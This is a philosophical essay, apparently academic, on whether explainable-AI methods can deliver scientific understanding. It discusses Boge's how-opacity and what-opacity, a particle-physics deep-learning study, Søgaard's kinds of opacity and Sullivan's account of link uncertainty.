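# Can explainable AI deliver scientific understanding? Explaining how networks learn and explaining what their outputs mean

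## Prediction, explanation and understanding: the background

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research into methods meant to make a machine-learning model, or its outputs, understandable to people. Much of the demand for it comes from outside science. For example, a bank that refuses a loan on a computer's advice should be able to give a reason. Scientists want XAI too, because they use deep neural networks, which are machine-learning models with very many adjustable parts, to predict things that their theories cannot, and they would like to know why those things happen. XAI seems the obvious way to find out, since it starts from an unexplained prediction and ends with an explanation, but it is difficult to say what that explanation explains.

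A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists struggled for decades to infer the shape from the sequence of the chain. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a network from Google's DeepMind, succeeded at CASP, a biennial contest in structure prediction. Its structures overlapped on average by about 90% with the ones that experimenters had determined. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, an introduction to a set of philosophical papers on machine learning, point out that this success explained neither how proteins fold nor how AlphaFold2 itself works. Biologists care mostly about the folding, whereas XAI seems to be about the network. Philosophers disagree over whether learning about the network helps anyone to understand the protein.

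### What a network is and how training shapes it

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and numbers come out (the probability that the photograph shows a cat). In between sit layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with one such layer between input and output computes

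f(x) = w · max(0, Wx + b) + c

where x is the list of inputs, W and w hold the weights, and b and c are the constants. A deep network repeats the step inside the formula many times over.

One textbook network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units. The first unit computes x₁ + x₂. The second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. It is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or". The network has nine parameters, and none of them on its own means anything like "exclusive". To see what the network computes, a person has to look at all of it and know what the inputs stand for.

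That is easy with nine parameters, but Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, write that networks typically have millions of weights and that the largest have trillions. They add that symbols in the models scientists usually build stand for physical quantities such as temperature or mass, whereas a network contains no such explicit representations.

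Nobody sets these parameters by hand. An engineer chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, yᵢ is the right answer for example xᵢ, and ℓ is a penalty for error, for instance the squared difference. The training program then runs gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way:

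θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with η as the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step, and the loss drifts downward. Afterwards the engineers try the network on examples that they kept back. Good performance there means that the network has picked up some pattern that extends beyond the training set. But the procedure lowers the loss and does nothing else. Nothing in it favours parameters that a person could read, or a route to the answer that resembles the way the phenomenon comes about.

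In supervised learning, the kind just described, the right answers, or labels, come from people or from earlier measurements. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The network might group similar inputs together, or compress each input to a few numbers and reconstruct the original from those, with the reconstruction error as the loss. The difference matters a good deal to scientists because a label already expresses a human concept. A scientist who trains a network to separate "malignant" from "benign" at least knows what the output is about, but if the network instead sorts the data into seven clusters, the scientist has no names for them.

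### What philosophers mean by understanding

The word "understanding" can refer to the pleasant feeling that something seems to make sense, but philosophers of science mostly use it to mean an achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) points out that conspiracy theorists have plenty of the feeling without the achievement.

Michael Strevens's *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) gives the simplest account of understanding. It holds that a person understands why a phenomenon occurs if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of that story, but they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. Someone can also have a correct explanation without grasping it. They might know, on good authority,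 that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion but have no idea how the entailment goes, and so not understand Kepler's laws.

Henk de Regt's criterion for understanding is laxer than Strevens's about truth and stricter about the theory behind the explanation. Under this criterion, which Dellsén quotes in *Beyond Explanation*, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. According to *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms. For example, a good physicist can often see roughly what will happen before anyone does the calculation. Intelligibility therefore depends on who the scientists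 are, and de Regt and Dieks (2003) accept in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that it varies with context and can change over time.

Strevens and de Regt both hold that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it. Other philosophers start from objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject matter such as the American Civil War or the behaviour of gases. They doubt that it requires everything explanatory understanding does.

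In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Catherine Elgin (2023) argues that objectual understanding, the understanding of a subject matter, cannot consist exclusively of true beliefs, because science provides it through models, idealisations and outright distortions. Strevens answers this sort of argument with the standard model of an ideal gas, which leaves out the long-range forces that exist between molecules. He thinks the model, read properly, makes the true claim that those forces make no difference to the behaviour it explains. If Strevens is right, a falsehood in a model is harmless only where someone can translate it into a truth about what matters and what does not. This condition is hard to apply to a network whose parameters have no agreed meaning.

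Finnur Dellsén doubts that understanding requires explanation. On his account, to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations, that is, of what it depends on, what depends on it, and what makes no difference to it. Such a model usually supplies explanations too, but sometimes it cannot. The fine-structure constant, roughly 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, and physicists know its value only by measuring it. If nothing accounts for that value, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague still looking for a cause, but would have no explanation that the colleague lacked. Dellsén concedes that the argument is not conclusive, since someone who thinks understanding requires explanation can deny that the discovery adds any understanding.

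Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies illustrates the disagreement. If heavier things fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, yet the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster than both. The contradiction shows that the rate of fall does not depend on weight. Strevens says that a person who follows this reasoning understands falling better only if the intuitions at work in it are themselves part of the correct physical explanation; otherwise they merely have the impression of understanding. On Dellsén's account, the person does understand falling better, because they have learned that one thing does not depend on another. Dellsén's account seems more plausible here, because finding out that weight is irrelevant is surely progress, even for somebody who has never heard of general relativity.

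Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept the general idea of his account but object that it does not separate a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. For example, the standard equations for a population of hares and the lynx that eat them imply that the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Someone with only a list of dependencies would know that the growth of each population depends on the other, but would miss the cycles. Linnemann and Michels add that scientific understanding often includes an awareness of where a model stops being reliable. The objection is relevant to many XAI methods, which produce something like that list, a ranking of which inputs mattered.

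These definitions affect how much one should expect from XAI. If Strevens or de Regt is right, a network and its XAI tools help only where they lead somebody to an explanation of the phenomenon. Objectual understanding may require less. Buijsman and Durán report that the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have suggested machine learning can produce some objectual understanding merely by establishing correlations. Dellsén's version requires more than correlations. A falling barometer is correlated with storms, but storms do not depend on barometers, so a network that had learned only the correlation would add nothing to a Dellsén-style model of the weather except a hint about where to look.

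All of these authors would insist on distinguishing between understanding a model or theory and understanding a phenomenon by means of it. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, the old doctrine that burning things give off a special substance. Strevens observes that the chemists who believed the doctrine did not understand combustion, because there is no such substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a related distinction, due to John Greco, between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A map of Manhattan is ordinarily a vehicle for understanding the streets, which are the object. But someone could also study the map's colours and typefaces, and become an expert on the map without learning the streets. Similarly, a scientist who uses XAI on a network risks understanding the network without understanding the phenomenon it models.

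### Opacity, and four questions about a network

People often call neural networks black boxes. The philosophical term is "opaque", and its usual definition comes from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the parts of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could not know all of those elements. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they run too fast and involve too much for any human or group of humans to follow.

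The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, and it leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys's example is a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs to see and another finds trivial. So it makes little sense to ask whether a network is opaque without asking what someone is trying to find out about it. Boge takes up this point when he calls networks doubly opaque, in how they function and in what they learn. To assess what XAI can do, it helps to make a finer division, into four questions.

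Suppose that a hospital trains a network on photographs of skin tumours which pathologists have labelled malignant or benign, and that the network does well on new photographs. (Emily Sullivan, a philosopher whose work Buijsman and Durán discuss, uses a similar classifier as an example.)

The training question is how optimisation produces a network that performs well. An answer would involve the loss function, the step size, the number of layers, and how errors shrink during training.

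The computation question is how the trained network turns an input into an output. To answer it, we would follow a single photograph through the layers. We might find that some early units respond to edges and that later units combine the edges into outlines.

The content question is what information in the data the network's outputs depend on. They might depend on the raggedness of the tumour's border, its uneven colour, or the ruler that doctors tend to lay beside lesions that already look worrying.

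The last question, the world question, is what in the world makes that information predictive. If the network relies on ragged borders, they are predictive because of how malignant cells grow and spread. If it relies on rulers, the explanation is doctors' habits, which are real but don't help anyone understand cancer.

A researcher can answer either the computation question or the content question without answering the other, though the two are easily confused. A researcher can crop the ruler out of the photographs, see the verdicts change, and learn something about content without looking inside the network. Another might follow every multiplication from pixel to verdict and fail to notice that the network is a ruler detector, just as someone could study the nine parameters of the small network above and miss the "exclusive or".

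"Explaining optimisation" means answering the training question, and "explaining outputs" means answering the content question. The world question is the one the scientist set out to answer. Buijsman and Durán, following Sanja Srećković and colleagues, draw a coarser distinction between process explanations, which concern how a model reached a particular prediction, and phenomenon explanations, which concern the thing predicted. Researchers generally agree that process explanations of large networks are hard to get, but they disagree about whether machine learning can provide phenomenon explanations at all.

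### The main families of XAI methods

Attribution methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these scores. A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, usually as a heat map laid over the image. Integrated gradients add up these sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one, so the scores sum to the difference between the two outputs. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features.

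Local surrogate models are simpler models that approximate the network near one input. The best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to those outputs.

A concept probe tests for a concept that researchers already have, such as "ragged border". They train a small classifier to detect the concept from the network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, that activity contains information about the concept.

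Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the features and computations inside a trained network. Researchers often test a proposed mechanism by altering the relevant part of the network and seeing whether the output changes as they expected.

### Four positions

Boge argues that one can know how a network learns without knowing what it has found in the data, which is what scientists need to know to understand a discovery. Sullivan holds that a network's opacity is often irrelevant, because understanding mainly requires evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A more hopeful view is that XAI can yield understanding of the world, provided scientists treat its explanations as hypotheses and test them. The most sceptical view is that XAI explains models and not the world, so any understanding of the phenomenon must come from elsewhere.

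## The view that knowing how a network learns leaves open what it has found

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science at TU Dortmund University, argued in 2022 that deep learning could leave scientists with discoveries they cannot understand, and that explaining how networks learn would not necessarily help. His argument begins with the claim that a trained network's parameters do not stand for anything.

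### Parameters that stand for nothing

Boge's example is the small exclusive-or network described earlier. In the formula f(x) = w · max(0, Wx + b) + c, every entry of W is 1, b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0. If both inputs are 1, then Wx is (2, 2), adding b gives (2, 1), and the output is 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The other cases go the same way:

| Input x | Wx + b | Hidden units after max(0, ·) | Output |
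|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Calling this function "exclusive or" assumes that 1 means true and 0 means false. Under the opposite convention, the same nine numbers compute "if and only if", which is true when two statements are both true or both false. The inputs could also represent the positions of two switches on a staircase, and the output whether the lamp is lit. These readings come entirely from what people take the inputs and outputs to be, since nothing in W, b, w or c favours one over another.

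Boge contrasts this with the equation for a damped oscillator, which describes something that swings back and forth less and less:

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0

When physicists use the equation for a weight on a spring, X is the weight's position, t is time, γ measures friction, and ω measures how fast the weight swings. Other scientists can use the same equation for a chemical concentration that oscillates around a baseline, where γ measures whatever makes the oscillation die down. The exclusive-or network's weights have no such meaning to begin with, so reinterpreting the network changes only what its output means. In a trained network, the weights are just the numbers that made the loss small.

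Most models in science contain falsehoods, and Boge does not object to those. Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation moves black and white counters around a chessboard, which is hardly how people choose houses. But the counters stand for people and the rules for their preferences, so the model can at least show how segregation might arise from mild preferences. Boge compares networks to the Rydberg formula instead:

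1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength of a line in the spectrum of hydrogen, R is a constant, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ larger than n₁. The formula gives the right wavelengths but doesn't explain them, as Niels Bohr's model of the atom later did. Boge calls models like this formula instrumental, meaning that they can predict well even though most of their elements have no content.

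One of the referees of his paper objected that training may, after all, produce a model of the data inside the network, which scientists would only have to read. In networks that recognise images, single units often respond to things that people recognise too, such as edges or hues. Even in the exclusive-or network, the second hidden unit gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so anyone who has learned some logic will say that it computes "and".

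Boge replied that models are tools conscious agents use to represent things. He doubts that networks are such agents, so he thinks the internal model does not exist unless a scientist constructs it. He treats talk of a model inside the network as a metaphor for the fact that people can get ideas for new models by interpreting the network in the right way.

This reply depends on a contested view of what models are, and it does not fully answer the objection. If a unit reliably responds to some feature of the data, scientists can use that fact whether or not the network represents anything. Climate scientists similarly infer past droughts from tree rings without supposing that trees have a concept of drought.

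*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) gives a better answer. It draws on experiments by Bau and colleagues, who matched hidden units in image-recognition networks to labelled parts of photographs and found units that corresponded to houses and dogs. When they set the "tree" units in a picture-generating network to zero, trees disappeared from its pictures. Boge accepts that such units play some of the roles that concepts play in human reasoning, and he calls them functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some task outside that set.

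His evidence that they are only proxies is the picture generator's mistakes. Some of its units produced greyish-violet smudges, which appeared alongside the beds in its pictures of bedrooms. A person who had the concept of a bed would never connect beds with such smudges. Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

He also allows, in the same paper, that a network's function taken as a whole may represent something about the system that produced the data. This is a sizeable concession. He no longer claims that a network's parts mean nothing, only that finding out what they track takes further work and human concepts. But this weaker claim is enough for the rest of his argument.

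Finding out what a network has learned is hard. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, reviews methods for finding concepts in hidden layers. He reports evidence that networks can represent non-trivial relations between concepts, but judges our ability to identify the concepts "severely limited". Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, adds that units tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated features. Kieval also notes that a probe may show that a network uses meaningful information without giving scientists anything they can use to reason about the phenomenon.

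Kieval's criticism applies to generic networks, which engineers use on any data with few assumptions about the subject. He thinks a network can represent a phenomenon when scientists have built theory about that phenomenon into its architecture. So Boge's premise is safest for generic networks and weaker for one like AlphaFold2, whose designers built in a good deal of physics and geometry.

### Three steps from a prediction to an explanation

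If the network does not supply the concepts, people have to. Following de Regt, Boge holds that a model yields understanding only if its representations are conceptually rich enough to make the mechanism intelligible. He thinks scientists can use a network to reach that understanding in three steps. First, they conceptualise the inputs and outputs before training. Next, they establish what the trained network represents, given those concepts. Finally, they use background knowledge to connect what it represents to the mechanisms behind the data.

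His main example is the search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva that smashes protons together. New particles decay almost at once, so physicists have to infer them from the debris.

Physicists apply many concepts to the data before any network processes it. They interpret the detectors' electrical signals as energy left behind by passing particles, join these deposits into tracks, and use the tracks to work out each particle's type and momentum. They also simulate "signal" collisions, in which the hypothetical particle appears, and "background" collisions, which produce similar debris without it. These two categories become the labels for training.

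Establishing what the trained network represents takes some statistics. For a collision with measurements x, physicists would like to know the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p(x | signal) / p(x | background)

which measures how much more probable those measurements are if the particle was there. No other quantity separates two hypotheses better, but physicists usually cannot write it down, because each collision involves too many measurements. A network can approximate it. Suppose that the training set holds equal numbers of both kinds of collision, and that the network's output s(x) estimates the probability that a collision is signal. Then s(x) / (1 − s(x)) is an estimate of r(x). The physicists can read the output this way only because they know what the labels mean.

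Finally, the physicists run the network on real collisions. If it classifies more of them as signal than background processes alone would lead it to, they may infer that the particle exists. The theory of the particle then explains the excess.

Nearly all of the understanding here comes from the physicists' theories, though the network performs an intermediate step that the physicists could not have done by hand. Boge doesn't object to this. He says that deep learning will promote understanding where scientists carry out the three steps skilfully, but he worries about cases in which they can't.

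### How-opacity and what-opacity

Boge starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and thinks that a network's learning can be opaque in two ways. How-opacity is ignorance of how a network changes its function in response to data. What-opacity is ignorance of what it has learned, which Boge describes as complex, non-obvious features of the data that let it tell cases apart. He calls these two dimensions of one problem and argues that they are independent because researchers can investigate either while holding the other fixed.

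Boge does not think how-opacity does much harm. Scientists have worked with something like it in computer simulations for decades. He borrows Sullivan's point that people can learn from Schelling's model without knowing which programming language it was written in, or whether it ran on a computer at all.

In his view, simulations have only this first kind of opacity. A climate scientist begins with a conceptual model of the atmosphere, turns it into equations, breaks the equations into small steps that a computer can handle, and writes the code. The simulation becomes harder to understand along the way. In the 1950s, a simulation of the global atmosphere kept becoming unstable, and modelers stabilized it by assuming that kinetic energy is conserved, which everybody knew to be false. But people put that assumption in and can look for it. A network's designers, by contrast, begin with a conception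 of the data and have to establish any deeper connection to the atmosphere afterwards.

Boge considers the reply that it may be just as unclear which features of a simulation's starting values are responsible for its success. He calls this a confusion and says that the algorithm, not the data, contains everything that makes the starting values lead to a particular result.

That can't be the whole difference, because after training, the parameters contain everything that makes a network's input lead to its output. The simulation and the network also differ in where their contents came from. Scientists wrote the simulation using concepts they already had, so they can go back to the text, however long and tangled, but no one wrote the network's parameters. This difference is real but one of degree. A simulation with many interacting parts and hand-tuned constants can puzzle the scientists who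 wrote it, and methods other than deep networks also extract patterns that nobody put in. Boge accepted the second point in 2024, when he wrote that his claims may hold for other complex machine-learning systems too.

### What a network found in simulated collisions

As evidence that networks find such features, Boge cites *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014). The study's design is directly relevant to what a network has learned, although the study is old for machine learning and physicists now use deep networks routinely.

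The study used 11 million simulated collisions. In the signal collisions, two gluons fuse into a heavy hypothetical Higgs boson, which decays in stages into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. In the background collisions, a pair of top quarks decays into the same particles. So a physicist cannot tell the two kinds of collision apart by which particles came out, and has to use the particles' momenta.

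Each collision came with 21 low-level features, which are close to what the detector measures: the momentum of each observed particle, the momentum that seems to be missing, and tags for jets of particles that probably came from bottom quarks. The authors also calculated seven high-level features from these. They were invariant masses, which physicists use to work out what a pair of particles came from. If a particle A decays into B and C, then

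m_A² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

where E is energy and p is momentum (in units that set the speed of light to 1). If the heavy Higgs was there, the masses reconstructed from its debris cluster around the Higgs's own mass. If it was not, they are spread differently. The formula thus contains a piece of physical insight about intermediate particles that no detector sees.

The study compared three methods: boosted decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions; a shallow network with one hidden layer; and a deep network with five layers of 300 hidden units each. Each method was trained on the low-level features alone, the high-level features alone, and both together, then tested on 500,000 new collisions. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal collision gets a higher output than a randomly chosen background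 collision. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Method | 21 low-level features | 7 high-level features | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The trees and the shallow network did better with the physicists' seven high-level variables than with the 21 low-level measurements from which the physicists had calculated them. But adding the seven variables to the measurements raised the deep network's score by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues inferred that deep networks "are automatically discovering the insight contained in the high-level features". They estimated that, for a sample with 100 signal collisions among about 1,000 background ones, the deep network would yield a significance of 4.9 standard deviations using only the measurements, compared with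 3.7 for the shallow network using both the measurements and the variables.

A network's scores alone do not show which intermediate quantities it computes, so this result does not establish that the deep network worked out the invariant masses. The masses are functions of the low-level features, so they add no information to them. If adding the masses hardly improves the scores, the network must already have had nearly all the discriminating power they offer, but it might have gained that power without computing the masses. Similarly, a network for the exclusive-or function whose hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and whose output adds the two, gives the same four answers as Boge's network but has no "and" unit.

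The authors did show that a network can approximate the masses. They trained separate networks to calculate the seven variables from the 21, and the deep networks had a mean squared error of about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for a linear formula. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the classifier did something similar. Boge also cites a 2018 study by Chang and colleagues, who erased the information about mass from comparable data and found that a network's performance collapsed.

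In the same study, a shallow network that was wide enough also did as well with the low-level features as with the physicists' variables. With 1,000 hidden units, it scored 0.788 on the low-level features and 0.783 on the high-level ones. But its score rose to 0.841 when it had both, so it had missed much of what the variables capture. The study's second test, on hypothetical supersymmetric particles, produced much smaller differences. The best deep network scored 0.876 with low-level features and 0.879 with all the features, while the shallow network scored 0.867 and 0.875. The physicists' variables added little there, so there was little for a deep network to rediscover.

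Boge emphasises the rediscovery most, but the table seems to me to contain better evidence for what-opacity. The deep network scored 0.800 with only the physicists' seven variables and 0.880 with the raw measurements, so it was using something that the seven variables leave out. The researchers compared the collisions that two of their networks accepted when each rejected 90% of the background. The shallow network with the seven variables favoured collisions whose masses were close to the expected values. The deep network with the raw measurements accepted those and also others further away. The researchers thought it likely that the deep network had found extra ways to cut into the region where background dominates, but they did not identify them.

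Invariant mass is a textbook quantity in particle physics, but no named quantity accounts for the extra 0.08. It could come from many small correlations rather than a single quantity that physicists might later define. That would still be what-opacity in Boge's sense.

Physicists have not turned the design of variables over to networks since then. Bhardwaj, Konar and Ngairangbam (2024), in *Foundations of automatic feature extraction at LHC*, write that the idea of networks "replacing the expert" is far from reality, and that building physics into the part of the network that extracts features has many advantages, including a better understanding of those features.

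### When discovery may outrun understanding

In the collider study, people could at least recognise part of what the network had found, because the collisions were simulated and physicists knew what had happened in each one. A network can also make a real discovery that scientists can understand. Boge mentions a network that helped astrophysicists find four new pulsars, which are spinning stars that emit regular pulses of radiation. Astrophysicists already had the concept of a pulsar and a theory of what pulsars are, so once they had confirmed the candidates, they knew what the objects were.

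Boge thinks that a gap between discovery and understanding becomes likely when four conditions hold together:

1. Scientists are exploring, with little theory to guide them.
2. They use an unsupervised network.
3. It predicts something unexpected.
4. Understanding that thing requires a radical change of concepts.

Each condition removes something that the three steps rely on. Without labels, nothing connects the network's output in advance to a theory of the phenomenon. A strong background theory would still suggest what kinds of explanation to try, but scientists turn to exploration where theory is thin. And if the finding calls for concepts that nobody has, scientists who try to interpret the network will use the concepts they have, and may well assign the finding the wrong meaning.

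Boge thought this could plausibly happen in particle physics. The Standard Model, the field's central theory, leaves out gravity and dark matter, and experiments had ruled out many of the favoured ways to extend it. Physicists can train networks to flag unusual collisions without specifying in advance what they are looking for. *Search for resonances decaying to an anomalous jet and a Higgs boson*, an analysis of data from the CMS detector at the LHC, used such a network and found no significant excess. Boge's scenario therefore remains hypothetical in particle physics.

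Boge supports this claim with two examples from the history of physics. In the nineteenth century, Michael Faraday introduced the idea of magnetic lines of force during exploratory experiments. According to the historian Friedrich Steinle, whom Boge cites, Faraday needed two decades to develop the concept fully. It eventually led to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Niels Bohr's model of the atom is the more dramatic example. Ernest Rutherford's scattering experiments had produced results that physicists could not make sense of with existing concepts, and Bohr explained several of them by supposing that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. This helped lead to quantum theory, which brought in mathematics that most physicists did not know and ideas, such as superposition, that would have seemed absurd to their teachers.

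These cases show that the right concepts can arrive long after the findings, that this gap can occur without a neural network, and that people have closed it before. But a network might produce a finding that nobody can even describe. Faraday could see and draw the pattern that iron filings make around a magnet well before he had a theory, whereas physicists using an anomaly detector might have only a set of collisions and a score for each.

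But they would still have the collisions. They could plot them in every variable they know, tune the free parameters of existing proposals to see if one fits, or check whether they had misjudged the background. Boge mentions the last two. The predicament he describes arises only if all such attempts fail. The probability of that is hard to estimate, and I doubt it is very high for any particular anomaly, but a field that produces enough anomalies might eventually find one that no such attempt explains.

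Boge accepts that connecting a network's output to a mechanism can be difficult in much more ordinary circumstances than the four conditions describe. He also accepts that scientists might succeed even when all four hold, because people with the necessary strange ideas may turn up, as they did for quantum theory. But he thinks hoping for geniuses is an unsatisfying plan.

Boge (2025) sketches three paths by which machine learning and XAI may lead to an understanding of phenomena. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* is more pessimistic, arguing that the conditions for getting explanatory understanding from a network are hard to meet on any of several accounts of explanation.

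In his 2024 paper Boge renamed the worry the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network has this problem if it relies on real features that generalise well but for which people have no concept. This is the reverse of what machine-learning researchers call a Clever Hans problem, in which a network gets the right answers by relying on some accident of the data, such as the ruler beside the tumour. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

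### A rival distinction, and a loose definition

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, divides opacity differently. He calls a network inference-opaque if human experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the output it does for a given input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data.

He then asks which properties of neural networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. To find out, he takes a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree, and gives it one of these properties at a time. A tree with a million branches is inference-opaque, so size is enough to cause that kind. If a model learns from small batches of data and the result depends on their order, it is training-opaque even with only two parameters. But parts that lack an obvious meaning cause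 neither kind. Søgaard argues that a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than mass, which one can calculate as volume times density.

That last point challenges Boge, whose argument relies heavily on parameters having no meaning. If Søgaard is right, networks are hard to understand mostly because they are big, and a small enough network would be transparent. The exclusive-or network supports this, since anyone can work out what it does in a minute or two. But the Rydberg formula suggests that size isn't the only obstacle to understanding. The formula fits on one line, and physicists could see exactly how the wavelengths depended on two whole numbers, but they had no idea why until Bohr explained it. So a model can be completely transparent in Søgaard's sense and still leave the phenomenon unexplained.

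Søgaard also gives an argument that helps Boge. Suppose one network reaches its final parameters through training, and another starts with the same parameters by chance, before seeing any data. Because the two compute the same function, they are equally inference-opaque, and their outputs depend on the same information in any photograph or collision they are given, even though only one has been trained. The content question therefore has the same answer for both networks, while the training question has an answer only for the trained one. This shows that the two questions are distinct, though answering one may still help with the other.

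The two distinctions line up with the four questions about a network roughly as follows:

| Question | Boge | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Training: how does optimisation arrive at the network? | How-opacity | Training opacity |
| Computation: how does the trained network turn input into output? | How-opacity, when he compares networks with simulations | Inference opacity |
| Content: what information do the outputs depend on? | What-opacity | Inference opacity |
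| World: what makes that information predictive? | Neither; this belongs to his third step | Neither |

The middle rows show where Boge's definitions are loose. He defines how-opacity in terms of how a network changes in response to data, which is a matter of training. But he also says it is continuous with the opacity of simulations, which are not trained in that sense. A simulation is opaque in how it gets from its starting values to its result, so how-opacity must also cover the computation question. Søgaard's inference opacity combines computation and content.

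What-opacity is harder to define. "What was learned" could mean the information that the outputs depend on, an intermediate quantity that the network calculates, or the concept that a scientist would use to describe either of these. The collider study supports claims about the first fairly well and claims about the second only indirectly. Boge also describes what-opacity as not knowing what about the data drives the learning, which makes it partly a question about training. A feature might influence a network early in training but make no difference to its final outputs.

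Beisbart (2026) sees a similar difficulty with opacity in general. Either the word is an umbrella term for whatever makes it difficult to achieve various things with machine learning, or philosophers should reserve it for one problem that explains the others. Even so, Gim applies Boge's distinction to current XAI methods in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* and argues that many of them leave it largely unresolved what structure a network has learned.

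Boge's later summary, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, describes the new dimension of opacity more precisely, as a lack of clarity about what information an AI system extracts from data when humans can hardly recognise that information themselves. This is the content question with an added condition about human abilities. The description also makes what-opacity relative to people and times, as Humphreys's definition requires. Physicists who know about invariant mass can test whether a network depends on it, and if it does, that part of what the network has learned is no longer opaque to them. Physicists who lacked the concept would not know what to test for.

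## The view that evidence, not transparency, is what understanding needs

Boge worries that nobody can tell what a network has found, but Emily Sullivan thinks philosophers pay too much attention to the insides of models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without understanding the model very well. She thinks that when they fail, it is mainly because they lack evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, a problem she calls link uncertainty.

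### A model made of coins

Her test case is Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling put two types of coin on a chequerboard and left some squares empty. The coins stand for residents of two races, who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own race. A coin with too few matching neighbours moves to the nearest empty square, and this goes on until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a resident with eight neighbours would accept being outnumbered five to three.

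Schelling's model shows that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. To explain how real cities became segregated, researchers also need evidence that people move for the reason the model assumes. Nobody had such evidence in 1971. Some came about twenty years later, though Sullivan calls it limited. If researchers had instead found that institutional racism caused all real segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow, but it would not have explained why any real city was segregated.

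So a transparent model can fail to explain. Sullivan also argues that an opaque model can succeed, because many details of how a model works make no difference to what people learn from it. A program can compute the factorial 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product (1, 2, 6, 24). It can also compute 3! first and then multiply by 4, finding 3! from 2! in the same way, and so on. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not have to know which method the computer uses. Similarly, people can learn from Schelling's model without knowing its programming language or the path of any one coin around the board.

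Sullivan accepts that the details matter if they change the result, or if the question is about the program itself. She also accepts that a model is little help to people who know only its inputs and outputs. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that it turns mixed boards into segregated ones, we would not know that it had anything to do with preferences.

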